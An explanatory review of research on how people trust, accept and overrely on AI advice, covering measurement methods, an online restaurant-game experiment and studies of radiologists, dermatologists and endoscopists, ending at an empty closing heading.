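# Overreliance on AI advice and the gap between reported trust and acceptance in high-risk decisions

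## Trust, acceptance and overreliance, and how each is measured

Overreliance on AI advice means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Long before language models existed, engineers and psychologists studied both errors in people who worked with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. In the usual setting today, a person makes the final decision with a system's recommendation on the screen. That person might be a doctor reading a scan or someone checking whether a news claim is true.

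Researchers often ask people who use AI advice how much they trust the system, but the answers are a poor guide to what those people do. Some users who report high trust still decide for themselves, and some who report doubts follow the system's recommendations. This gap matters most when a wrong decision can injure someone or cost a lot of money. For example, a hospital cannot learn whether its staff would catch a tool's errors by asking only whether they trust it.

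Both errors happen outside the laboratory. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers, and lost part of the benefit. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for contrary evidence, and they treat it as one source of overreliance.

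### An attitude and an act

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. They place trust in a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the act. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

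Reported trust, sometimes called perceived trust, is how much a user says they trust a system. Acceptance is acting on a piece of advice, which researchers also call following, adherence, compliance, dependence or reliance. Delegation goes further than acceptance because the user hands over the decision without first seeing the system's answer. In one experiment, for example, people could let an AI judge a mushroom for them.

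Research in this field does not consistently distinguish trust from acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes a common usage in which behaviour itself counts as "demonstrated trust". Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), criticises a long list of studies for using acceptance as their measure of trust. A study that does this cannot detect a gap between the two.

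Many systems also present an explanation of why they gave their advice, such as a heat map over an image, a list of weighted factors, a set of similar examples or a written argument. An explanation is incorrect if its stated reasons are false, whether or not the advice is correct, so a system can give the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation.

### What "high-risk" means in an experiment

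In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) count a setting as high-stakes if a wrong decision may cause material, financial or health-related harm. They found that in several of the six studies they reviewed, the risk existed only in the instructions. Real stakes are rare in this research for ethical reasons. Some experimenters use points instead. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had psychology students steer a simulated ship away from collisions and lose points for bad turns. Others ask people to imagine the stakes. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) told crowdworkers to imagine they were about to publish verdicts on factual claims. Clinicians in such experiments usually judge imagined patients, and their answers don't affect anyone's treatment.

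It is unclear whether experiments that use points and imaginary patients overstate or understate overreliance. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely less when a right answer is worth more to them, so these experiments may overstate the problem. But Patton reads the older literature as showing that people usually depend more on automation as their tasks get harder and take up more of their attention, and a busy ward is more demanding than an online questionnaire. The choice of participants may also affect the results, since 20 of the 22 experiments in the Raees and Papangelis review recruited lay people or crowdworkers.

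### The measures

Researchers measure reported trust with rating scales. Patton cites a count of more than 30 ways of measuring trust. The most cited is a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, but many researchers write their own. The students in the ship experiment answered five questions on a ten-point scale from "Not at all" to "Always". The first was whether they trusted the system to give accurate advice, and the second was whether they had followed its advice. A trust score pooled over all five items would therefore include a report of acceptance, and would correlate with acceptance partly for that reason.

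The simplest measure of acceptance is the agreement rate, the share of a user's final decisions that match the AI's. However, it also counts decisions that match by coincidence. Suppose a user and an AI are each right on 80% of yes/no cases and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, so their decisions will match 68% of the time even if the user never looks at the AI's advice.

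The switch rate excludes those coincidences. The user answers first, sees the AI's answer and may then revise, and the experimenter counts how often users who initially disagreed with the AI switch to its answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this two-step procedure. However, asking for a first answer makes people think, and Warren and colleagues describe the same procedure, under the name "cognitive forcing", as a technique for reducing overreliance. Two-step experiments may therefore find less overreliance than ordinary use would produce.

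The delegation rate is the share of cases that users hand over to the system before seeing its answer. They have no specific answer to evaluate when they decide, so they rely on their general opinion of the system and of their own ability.

For numerical estimates, such as a price or a dose, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

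Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. It is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would give 4 in this example.

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was correct. For example, suppose two users see an AI's advice on the same 20 yes/no cases, and the AI is right on 16. Both follow its advice 15 times, but user A follows only right answers, while user B follows 11 right answers and all 4 wrong ones. Since rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question means choosing the right one, A also gets the four cases right where the AI was wrong.

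| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 75% | 75% |
| Correct final decisions | 95% | 55% |

A and B agree with the AI equally often, but A scores higher than the AI's 80%, while B would have done much better by always following it. B overrelies on the AI in some cases and underrelies on it in others. This pattern is fairly common in real data and can't be detected from a single acceptance rate.

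So the useful experiments report acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately. In Pharmer and colleagues' first ship experiment, students followed the aid on 72% of the turns where it was right and 68% of those where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also reports results for right and wrong advice separately. People accepted right advice more often with written explanations (74.6%) than without them (69.9%). They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An overall acceptance rate would have shown that reliance increased, but not whether people were accepting more right advice or more wrong advice.

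Researchers measure overreliance in more than one way. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a user overrelies whenever her final answer matches wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter count in 2023, which ten of the 22 experiments use. It excludes cases where the user's first answer was the same as the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. It uses two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the right answer, out of those where she began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, out of those where she began right and the AI was wrong. If user B had made two of the AI's four mistakes before seeing its advice, the traditional count would still give four cases of overreliance, while the stricter count would give two.

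### When following advice pays

Much of the gap between trust and acceptance has a rational source. When a user and an adviser disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so following the advice helps only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the user. The adviser's accuracy alone does not determine this.

Suppose a user thinks her adviser is right 80% of the time and she is right 85% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, only the adviser will be right in 12% of cases (0.80 × 0.15) and only she will be right in 17% (0.85 × 0.20). They therefore disagree in 29% of cases, and the adviser is right in about 41% of those. She should keep her own answer when they disagree, even though she may truthfully report high trust in the adviser. This holds even if their errors are related, because the cases where both are right count equally toward both accuracies. The difference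 between the share of cases where only she is right and the share where only the adviser is right always equals the difference between their accuracies, which here is five percentage points in her favour.

By the same arithmetic, a user can have good reason to follow an adviser she trusts little. An example is a user who thinks the adviser is right 60% of the time and she is right only 50% of the time.

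This comparison goes back to John Lee and Neville Moray, who in 1994 compared operators' trust in automation with their confidence in their own manual control. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) use the term "confidence vs. trust hypothesis" for the idea that people do a task by hand when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the system, and rely on the system when their trust is higher. Patton tested the hypothesis with new tasks. People with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more, both in a simulated warehouse and when identifying hostile ships.

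The rule is an incomplete account of what people ought to do, partly because it depends on beliefs, which can be wrong. Self-confidence is the user's own estimate of the chance that her unaided answer is right. If the user above is actually right 70% of the time, refusing the advice lowers her accuracy by ten points, and raising her trust from 80% to 84% would not change her behaviour. Self-confidence also differs from self-rated familiarity, which is how well she says she knows the task, and from measured expertise, which a test, professional training or her actual performance establishes.

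The rule also applies case by case. Somebody who is right 85% of the time overall may be close to guessing on a few hard cases, and there she should defer to an adviser that is right 80% of the time. A user who goes by her general record will refuse advice exactly where she needs it. (The adviser may be weaker on those cases too, which makes the judgement harder still.)

The rule also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose an AI answers "no tumour", but a doctor who has weighed everything still puts the chance of a tumour at 20%. If missing a tumour would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, following the AI carries an expected harm of 2 (0.2 × 10), and ordering the biopsy 0.8 (0.8 × 1). She should reject the AI's advice even though it is probably correct. On a measure that counts only right and wrong answers, this looks like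 underreliance.

### How well trust predicts acceptance

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence to see whether people who trust automation more also depend on it more. On average, the correlation across people was "quite low". An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, gives a weighted average of .15. Squaring that figure shows that variation in trust is associated with about 2% of the variation in dependence.

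The individual results ranged from −.23 to .71, but the extremes deserve little weight. The .71 comes from an experiment with six participants, which also produced a −.16. Larger samples do not show a clear link either. One with 98 people gave values between −.22 and .20.

Some single experiments found higher correlations. In the first ship experiment, which Patton's average already includes, Pharmer and colleagues found a correlation of .45 between trust and compliance among 72 students. Trust therefore accounted for only about 20% of the variation in compliance. In a newer experiment, Warren and colleagues studied 208 people who checked factual claims with the help of a language model. The correlation between trust and how often participants used the model's verdicts was .425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Each participant saw eight claims with the model's verdict,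 its stated certainty and the underlying documents. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. The model was wrong on half of the claims. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research, and they used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

Warren and colleagues report a pooled correlation of .425 between trust and use of the AI, but the correlations within their three groups are all negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35). A pooled correlation can have the opposite sign from every subgroup's only if the groups differ widely in average trust and average use, and the same paper found no effect of explanation type on either. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign, and until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak support for a moderate link.

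An older study, Lee's (1992) *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, seems to contradict all of this. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose controllers sometimes failed, and Lee tracked their ratings from trial to trial. A model with trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. But Patton's table lists three correlations between trust and use from an 18-person study that Lee and Moray published the same year, and all three are slightly negative.

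The two results come from different comparisons. Lee's model follows the same operators over time and includes their self-confidence and habits. A correlation across people compares one person's trust rating with another's, but people use scales differently, so a 7 from a cautious rater may reflect more trust than a 9 from a generous one. The correlation also leaves out self-confidence, which is half of the decision under the rule above. Trust may well help explain why an operator switches the automation off at a particular time, yet be nearly useless for predicting which of two operators will accept more advice.

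Some of the gap also comes from how trust and acceptance are measured. A trust rating is usually one overall judgement at the end of a session, while acceptance is a series of decisions about particular cases. In the second ship experiment, compliance fell from about 81% on the easiest problems to 64% on the hardest, where the aid also made most of its errors. A single rating cannot show that change. Acceptance is also a noisy measure, because in a session with four wrong recommendations, one lapse of attention changes a participant's overreliance by 25 percentage points.

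Trust ratings also seem to change more readily than behaviour. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which participants' stated trust fell further than their reliance after they had seen the AI make errors. People who give up a tool have to do the work themselves, which takes more effort than saying they have lost confidence in it.

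Trust may be more strongly related to checking than to acceptance. In the fact-checking experiment, the more participants trusted the AI, the less they relied on the underlying documents (a correlation of −.29) and the more they relied on its explanations (.26). Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and how much people visually monitored the automation, twice the size of the link between trust and acceptance. That average comes from very few experiments, one of which had six participants. Two users can accept the same share of an AI's advice when only one of them has read the documents, and only that user can notice when the advice is wrong.

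## Players of a restaurant game who trusted the adviser more and followed it less

People who think they know a task may trust an adviser more and still follow its advice less. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, found this pattern among 529 people who played an online game about restaurant bills. The researchers also tested the players' knowledge of the game, so they could compare it with how much the players said they knew.

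### The game and its adviser

The Diner's Dilemma is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Here, three players repeatedly eat together and split every bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster, and earns points for the quality of her dish relative to her share of the bill.

| What the other two order | Points for a hot dog | Points for a lobster |
|---|---|---|
| Two hot dogs | 20.00 | 24.00 |
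| One hot dog, one lobster | 12.00 | 17.14 |
| Two lobsters | 8.57 | 13.33 |

These payoffs fit a lobster that is twice as good as a hot dog and costs three times as much. In any single round, a diner earns more by ordering lobster, whatever the others order, because the others share its price. But the three diners get 20 points each if they all order hot dogs and 13.33 each if they all order lobster.

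Over many rounds, the best order depends on how the other two diners react. In the experiment, a computer played both of them. They usually copied the player's previous order, but sometimes answered a hot dog with a lobster or the reverse. If they always copied her, hot dogs would earn her 20 points a round in the long run and lobsters 13.33. If each of them tossed a coin instead, lobsters would average 17.90 points and hot dogs 13.14. The player therefore had to work out how the other diners were reacting to her orders. She played three games of 55 to 60 rounds, and the diners' habits changed between games. Lobster was the best order in the first and third games, and hot dog was the best in the second.

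An adviser called the Dining Guru estimated the companions' habits from earlier rounds and recommended the dish with the higher expected score. Players saw the recommendation only if they moved the mouse over the Guru's picture. They could also ignore it and study a panel of past orders, since the screen showed all the information the Guru used. The experimenters told players that the Guru could be wrong and that following its advice was optional.

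Schaffer and colleagues built 12 versions of the Guru and gave each player one. Half of the versions explained the advice with a bar chart of the points to expect from each dish. Half worked automatically, while the rest required the player to enter her own estimates of the companions' habits with sliders. The Guru's estimates were either accurate or shifted at random by up to 25 or up to 50 percentage points, depending on the version. With the largest errors, its recommendation flipped in almost every round.

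### Claimed familiarity and tested knowledge

Before the game, players rated their own familiarity with the Diner's Dilemma, a related game about public goods, and "abstract trust games" in general. After a training session, an 11-question test measured their expertise. The questions covered the price and quality of each dish and the best order against companions with given habits. After the last game, players rated whether they had trusted the Guru, could rely on it, and would advise a friend to take its advice.

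Players who rated their familiarity higher tended to score lower on measured expertise (β = −0.304). This means that a difference of one standard deviation in familiarity went with a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in expertise, in the opposite direction. A player one standard deviation above the average in claimed familiarity got about half a question fewer right than a player of average familiarity. *Quantitative Modeling of Dynamic Human-Agent Cognition* (Schaffer, Humann and colleagues, 2020) also reports a negative relation among 526 users of a film recommender.

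Both tests were narrow. The film test asked about rating statistics, such as which genre has the highest average rating, and a keen filmgoer could easily fail it. The restaurant test measured how much players remembered of the training they had just finished, so a low score may only mean that the player skimmed the training.

Players who claimed more familiarity reported more trust in the Guru (β = 0.241) but adhered to it less (β = −0.289). Adherence, the share of rounds in which a player's order matched the Guru's last recommendation, was about seven percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of familiarity. Measured expertise had no direct effect on trust or adherence. Players who scored well on the test followed the Guru slightly more, but only because they also kept better track of the game.

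Across all the players, trust in the Guru and adherence to its advice were weakly positively correlated (0.226), so these results do not mean that trusting the Guru made people follow it less. Familiarity went with more trust but less adherence, which weakened the link between the two. It explained only a small part of either, since the full statistical model accounted for 6.5% of the variation in trust and 15.9% in adherence.

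The adherence score also doesn't distinguish players who read the advice and rejected it from players who never asked for it. The average score was 33%, while a player who chose between the two dishes by tossing a coin would match about half of the recommendations. The average was this low because players who never opened the Guru scored zero. Players who claimed more familiarity also opened it less often, so much of their lower adherence probably came from not asking for advice. This also means that some players rated their trust in an adviser they had barely used since the practice rounds.

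### The cost of ignoring the Guru

Schaffer and colleagues ran simulations to see how often each version of the Guru would have picked the best dish and compared the results with the players' own record.

| Share of best orders | Players | Guru without errors | Guru with smaller errors | Guru with largest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 (lobster best) | 70% | 92% | 75% | 63% |
| Game 2 (hot dog best) | 46% | 65% | 62% | 56% |
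| Game 3 (lobster best) | 62% | 79% | 69% | 60% |
| All games | 59% | 78% | 68% | 60% |

Even the error-free Guru was right only 78% of the time, mostly because it had little information in the early rounds. Always following it would still have raised the average player's record by 19 percentage points. With the largest errors the gain would have been one point, and in two of the three games the players did better than that version. Ignoring the Guru was therefore an expensive mistake for some players and almost free for others. (The players' 59% includes whatever help they took from the Guru, so their unaided record may have been lower.)

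These are averages over whole games. Schaffer and colleagues do not report adherence separately for right and wrong recommendations, so their data cannot show whether the more familiar players rejected mainly right recommendations or mainly wrong ones.

### Politeness or an inflated view of one's own skill

Schaffer and colleagues had expected players who claimed high familiarity to distrust the Guru as well as ignore it. The simpler of their two explanations for the result is that players knew researchers were evaluating them and overstated their trust to be polite. That could explain high trust ratings, but not why players who claimed familiarity gave higher ratings than everyone else, or why they followed the Guru less.

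Politeness explains the pattern better if it also raised the familiarity ratings. Both questionnaires asked people how far they agreed with favourable statements, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will score high on both. Combined with inattention, this habit could produce the entire pattern. A worker in a hurry might claim to know the game, skim the training, do badly on the test, leave the Guru unopened and then agree that she had trusted it. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question but deliberately kept other inattentive players, reasoning that real users are often inattentive too. They used a short reasoning test to control for attention, but the model behind the main results does not include its scores.

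The other explanation is that these players thought the Guru gave good advice but believed they could do better. Under the rule comparing trust with self-confidence, this would explain both their high trust and their low adherence. The players who claimed high familiarity had no good grounds for such confidence. They chose the best dish slightly less often than others did (β = −0.103), by about one percentage point for each standard deviation of familiarity.

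However, Schaffer and colleagues used familiarity with the game as a stand-in for overconfidence, partly because the Diner's Dilemma has no community of competitive players among whom people could rank themselves. They did not ask players how well they expected to play, and someone can truthfully say she has heard of a game without thinking she is good at it.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) later measured overconfidence more directly, by comparing people's estimates of their own performance with their actual performance. People who overestimated themselves tended to underrely on an AI system. A tutorial corrected their self-assessment and improved their reliance, although it may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves. Underreliance can also come from a low opinion of the AI, and participants in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) underestimated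 how well the AI performed. A low opinion of the AI is a poor explanation for the restaurant players' behavior, because those who claimed more familiarity tended to trust the Guru more even though they followed it less.

Players' overestimation of their own skill is thus a reasonable explanation for why they followed the advice so little. Their high trust scores may reflect how people fill in questionnaires as much as actual trust.

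### What the bar chart changed

The chart had no overall effect on adherence. Schaffer and colleagues split the players into four groups by claimed familiarity. In the least familiar group, adherence was about 30% without the chart and about 40% with it. They found no effect in the other three groups and concluded that explanations sway only people who admit to knowing very little about the task. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the groups with and without the chart had between 50 and 90 players each, and the researchers do not report a test of whether the chart's effect on adherence differed by familiarity.

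The chart reduced awareness of the game among the players who claimed the most familiarity. The researchers measured awareness during the second game by hiding the screen and asking players to estimate how often they had ordered hot dogs and how each companion had responded to their orders. "Cognitive overload", the label in the paper's diagram of results, describes this loss of awareness better than "automation bias", the term Schaffer and colleagues use in their abstract. Automation bias includes accepting the machine's output, and these players did not follow the Guru more when they had the chart. Cognitive overload also fits the researchers' suggestion that the chart gave people too much to take in.

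The chart also seems to have slowed learning. Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, gave the same players the knowledge test again after the last game. The average score rose from 73.5% to 77.3%, but the chart, the sliders and the errors each led to lower scores on the second test than a plain, accurate, automatic Guru did.

Another part of the experiment gives better evidence of automation bias. Players followed the Guru less as its errors grew when they had to enter their own estimates, but not when the Guru was automatic. Its errors were hard to notice without the chart, and players who had no part in producing the advice had less reason to look for them.

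The players in this abstract game were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who received $3 for completing the study and lost only points when they ordered badly. Schaffer and colleagues warn that self-confident users may behave differently when the risk is high. Real risk could make such people more willing to consult an adviser or more determined to decide for themselves, and the game gives no way to tell which.

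### Student records and a partial replication

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) measured trust, acceptance and self-rated knowledge in an experiment with a more realistic task. Its 298 online participants imagined they were assigning support to university students. They read the records of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance, and four were wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer straight away, and the others had to make their own prediction first. Within each half, some participants also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction.

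As in the restaurant game, participants who said they had the knowledge needed for the task reported more trust in the AI (β = 0.24, almost the same figure as in 2019). The link was stronger among those who had answered first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who found the records easy to judge trusted the AI because it confirmed what they already thought. This cannot explain much in the restaurant game, where the players who claimed the most familiarity looked at the advice least. Another experiment, *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), also found higher trust among people with more expertise in language models, though this is knowledge of the tool rather than the task.

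The acceptance result did not hold, as self-rated knowledge had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or accepted its wrong answers. Participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases. Those who answered first switched to its answer in 35% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Trust correlated at .25 with both measures, close to the weak link between trust and adherence in the restaurant game.

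One reason not to treat this as a refutation is that the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people wanted it, so nobody could score low by not opening the adviser. If the restaurant players who claimed high familiarity differed from the rest mainly in how often they asked for advice, that difference could not show up here.

The experiment also had little power to detect differences between people. With 15 cases and an average agreement rate of 73%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in individual rates, and the observed standard deviation was 12.5. Either participants hardly differed in their willingness to follow the AI, or 15 cases were too few to show the differences. The restaurant game had 173 rounds, so chance would account for less than four points of its 25-point spread.

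Spillner and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge but did not test it. Participants gave these ratings only after the 15 decisions, when seeing the AI agree with them might already have raised their opinion of themselves. The experiment therefore cannot show whether those who claimed knowledge had it. Two-thirds of participants claimed it, yet those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right in only 67% of their initial answers, compared with 73% for the AI.

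Two different tasks therefore support the finding that people who claim knowledge trust the adviser more. The evidence that they accept less of its advice comes mainly from the restaurant game, and that result may depend on whether users have to ask for advice. Microsoft's guide for product designers, *Overreliance on AI*, lists lack of domain expertise and low task familiarity together as factors that raise the risk of overreliance, a common assumption that neither experiment does much to support. In the restaurant game, the people who claimed the most familiarity tended to score lower on the test, so a product team that asks users how well they know a task may identify the wrong users as safe.

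Spillner and colleagues also found that asking participants for a first answer increased overreliance. Participants who had answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer (β = 0.46). Designers use this procedure to reduce overreliance, and it did slow participants down, from an average of 13.8 minutes to 16.4. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to a second opinion. Their measure also counts cases where participants had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer, so some of the increase may come from people who became surer of their wrong answer once the AI agreed. The AI gave only four wrong answers in the experiment, so the size of the effect could depend heavily on which students those answers were about.

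## Radiologists and other specialists who are shown AI advice

The restaurant players who claimed to know the game tended to score worse on the knowledge test. Radiologists have years of training in the task on which an AI advises them, so studying them better shows how real expertise affects trust and acceptance. In experiments with doctors, specialists reject a lot of good advice but also accept a good deal of bad advice. This only partly supports the common view among researchers, which *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises, that experts rely too little on AI advice and novices too much.

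### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Internal and emergency doctors often read chest X-rays too, but with less training. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case history and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two, chosen at random.

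Some doctors were told that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others were told that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on par with experts. Human experts had actually written all the advice, so the two versions differed only in the label.

For every case, the doctors used seven-point scales to rate how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. Gaube and colleagues combined these into one quality rating. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as AI advice. Among the less specialised doctors, the difference was 0.22 points, which could be due to chance. Radiologists were also better at noticing bad advice, which they rated a full point lower than good advice.

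The doctors then accepted the suggested diagnosis, accepted it with a slight change, or replaced it with their own. The researchers scored an answer as correct if the doctor accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, whatever diagnosis replaced it. The accuracy scores therefore reflect how often doctors accepted the advice. Radiologists scored 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors scored 38 points higher. These figures, combined with the number of doctors who accepted both, one or neither of the wrong diagnoses, give approximate acceptance rates for each group.

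| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of AI-labelled advice against human-labelled advice | 0.53 lower | 0.22 lower (not significant) |
| Rating of wrong advice against right advice | 1.00 lower | 0.40 lower |
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 62% |
| Doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

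The less specialised doctors accepted more wrong advice than the radiologists did, but they also rejected more correct advice, so they were not simply deferring to the adviser.

The radiologists rated the AI lower but did not use it less. If they had discounted its advice, they would have scored worse than colleagues given human-labelled advice when the advice was right, and better when it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues found no significant sign of this in either group. Each doctor saw only one label, so the comparison cannot show whether the radiologists who rated the AI lowest also followed it least. However, the doctors' reported general attitude to AI did not predict who would accept wrong advice.

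They suggest that a half-point difference may be too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings did not reflect what radiologists thought. The doctors reported less confidence in their diagnoses when they had followed the wrong advice, so they did have some sense that it was doubtful.

The experiment does not show how much harm the wrong advice did, since nobody read the X-rays without advice. Some doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake alone. The gap between right and wrong advice was especially large in two cases with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss them.

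### Correct advice with arrows on the image

In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 doctors only correct advice. On half of each doctor's X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine doctors. Radiologists' 3.4-point gain was not statistically significant. When the advice had arrows and was labelled as coming from AI, the internal and emergency medicine doctors were right on 87% of cases, close to the 88% for radiologists who saw advice without arrows that was labelled as coming from a human.

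The less specialised doctors gained more, but the researchers did not use their model to test whether the two gains differed, and the radiologists had little room to improve. A more serious limitation is that all the advice was correct, so a doctor who accepted every diagnosis would have scored 100%. The arrows made doctors accept more advice, but the experiment cannot show whether they would also have accepted more wrong advice. In addition, a senior radiologist drew the arrows, and a real system may point to the wrong place.

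### Expertise that lowers trust

For *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) built a decision support system for chess, observed how people used it in an online experiment, and measured their trust with a survey. People with more expertise in the task trusted the system less. Ford and Keane (2022) report in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* that explanations in the same experiment raised trust among experts but not among non-experts. They suggest that experts can combine an explanation with what they already know, while it means little to people who don't understand the task.

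This differs from the restaurant game, where people who claimed familiarity trusted the adviser more but followed it less. The difference affects how to get specialists to use good advice. An expert who rejects advice because she distrusts the adviser will say so in a questionnaire, and an explanation that shows sound reasoning may change her mind. More evidence that the adviser is good may not sway a player who already thinks it is good but believes she is better. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment fit neither description, since they rated the AI lower and still followed it.

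### Dermatologists and endoscopists who answered first

Two experiments published in 2025 recorded what specialists thought before they saw the AI's answer. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. The dermatologists placed each lesion on a slider between benign and malignant, saw where the AI placed it, and could then change their answer. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not which of its answers were wrong.

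Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists to judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and may become cancerous. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heat map. Their table of decisions covers 1,034 judgements that endoscopists made first without the AI and then with it. In 16% of them, the endoscopist's final answer was wrong although the AI was right.

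| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 64% | 69% |
| Right after seeing the advice | 65% | 74% |
| AI right | 79% | 85% |
| Switched to the right answer, when they were wrong and the AI was right | 10% | 36% |
| Kept the right answer, when they were right and the AI was wrong | 86% | 71% |

Always following the AI would have raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about 14 percentage points and the endoscopists' by about 11. Roser and colleagues put the endoscopists' gain at around 16%, but that figure does not subtract the 5% of decisions in which the endoscopist ended up right and the AI was wrong. When only one of the doctor's first answer and the AI's answer was right, the AI's was the right one in 71% of cases for the dermatologists and 77% for the endoscopists.

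The dermatologists were also poor at choosing when to switch. They gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI could mislead them, and corrected a wrong one in only 10% of the cases where it could help. This is partly because the scoring counted the middle of the slider as wrong, so a small movement could lose a right answer, while correcting a wrong one often took a large movement. The weight of advice, which does not depend on that cut-off, was also low. On average, the dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way toward the AI's answer, and slightly further when the AI was right.

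Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI moved further toward its answers, but trust accounted for only 5.8% of the variation. They corrected more of their own mistakes and also gave up more right answers. Trust went with a greater willingness to move, not with better judgement about when to do so. (The paper says that trust explained 24% of the variation in how often dermatologists switched to right answers, but its own test statistic implies about 6%.)

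Dermatologists with more years in practice trusted the AI less and, partly for that reason, relied on it less, which matches what Bayer and colleagues found for expertise. But before seeing the advice, those with more than five years' experience were right about these images only slightly more often (64.1% of the time) than those with five years or less (63.5%). The more experienced doctors therefore had little reason to resist the AI more than their junior colleagues did.

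These dermatologists seem far more independent than the radiologists, who accepted half of the wrong advice they saw, in large part because the experiments counted mistakes differently. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 56% of cases, close to the radiologists' figure. But in 543 of those 625 cases, they had already been wrong or undecided before they saw the advice. Gaube and colleagues showed the radiologists the advice from the start, so their figure includes such mistakes.

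Giving a first answer may also have made the doctors more inclined to defend it. The evidence on this conflicts, since participants in the student-records experiment who answered first were more likely to end up with the AI's wrong answer.

### Why specialists hold back

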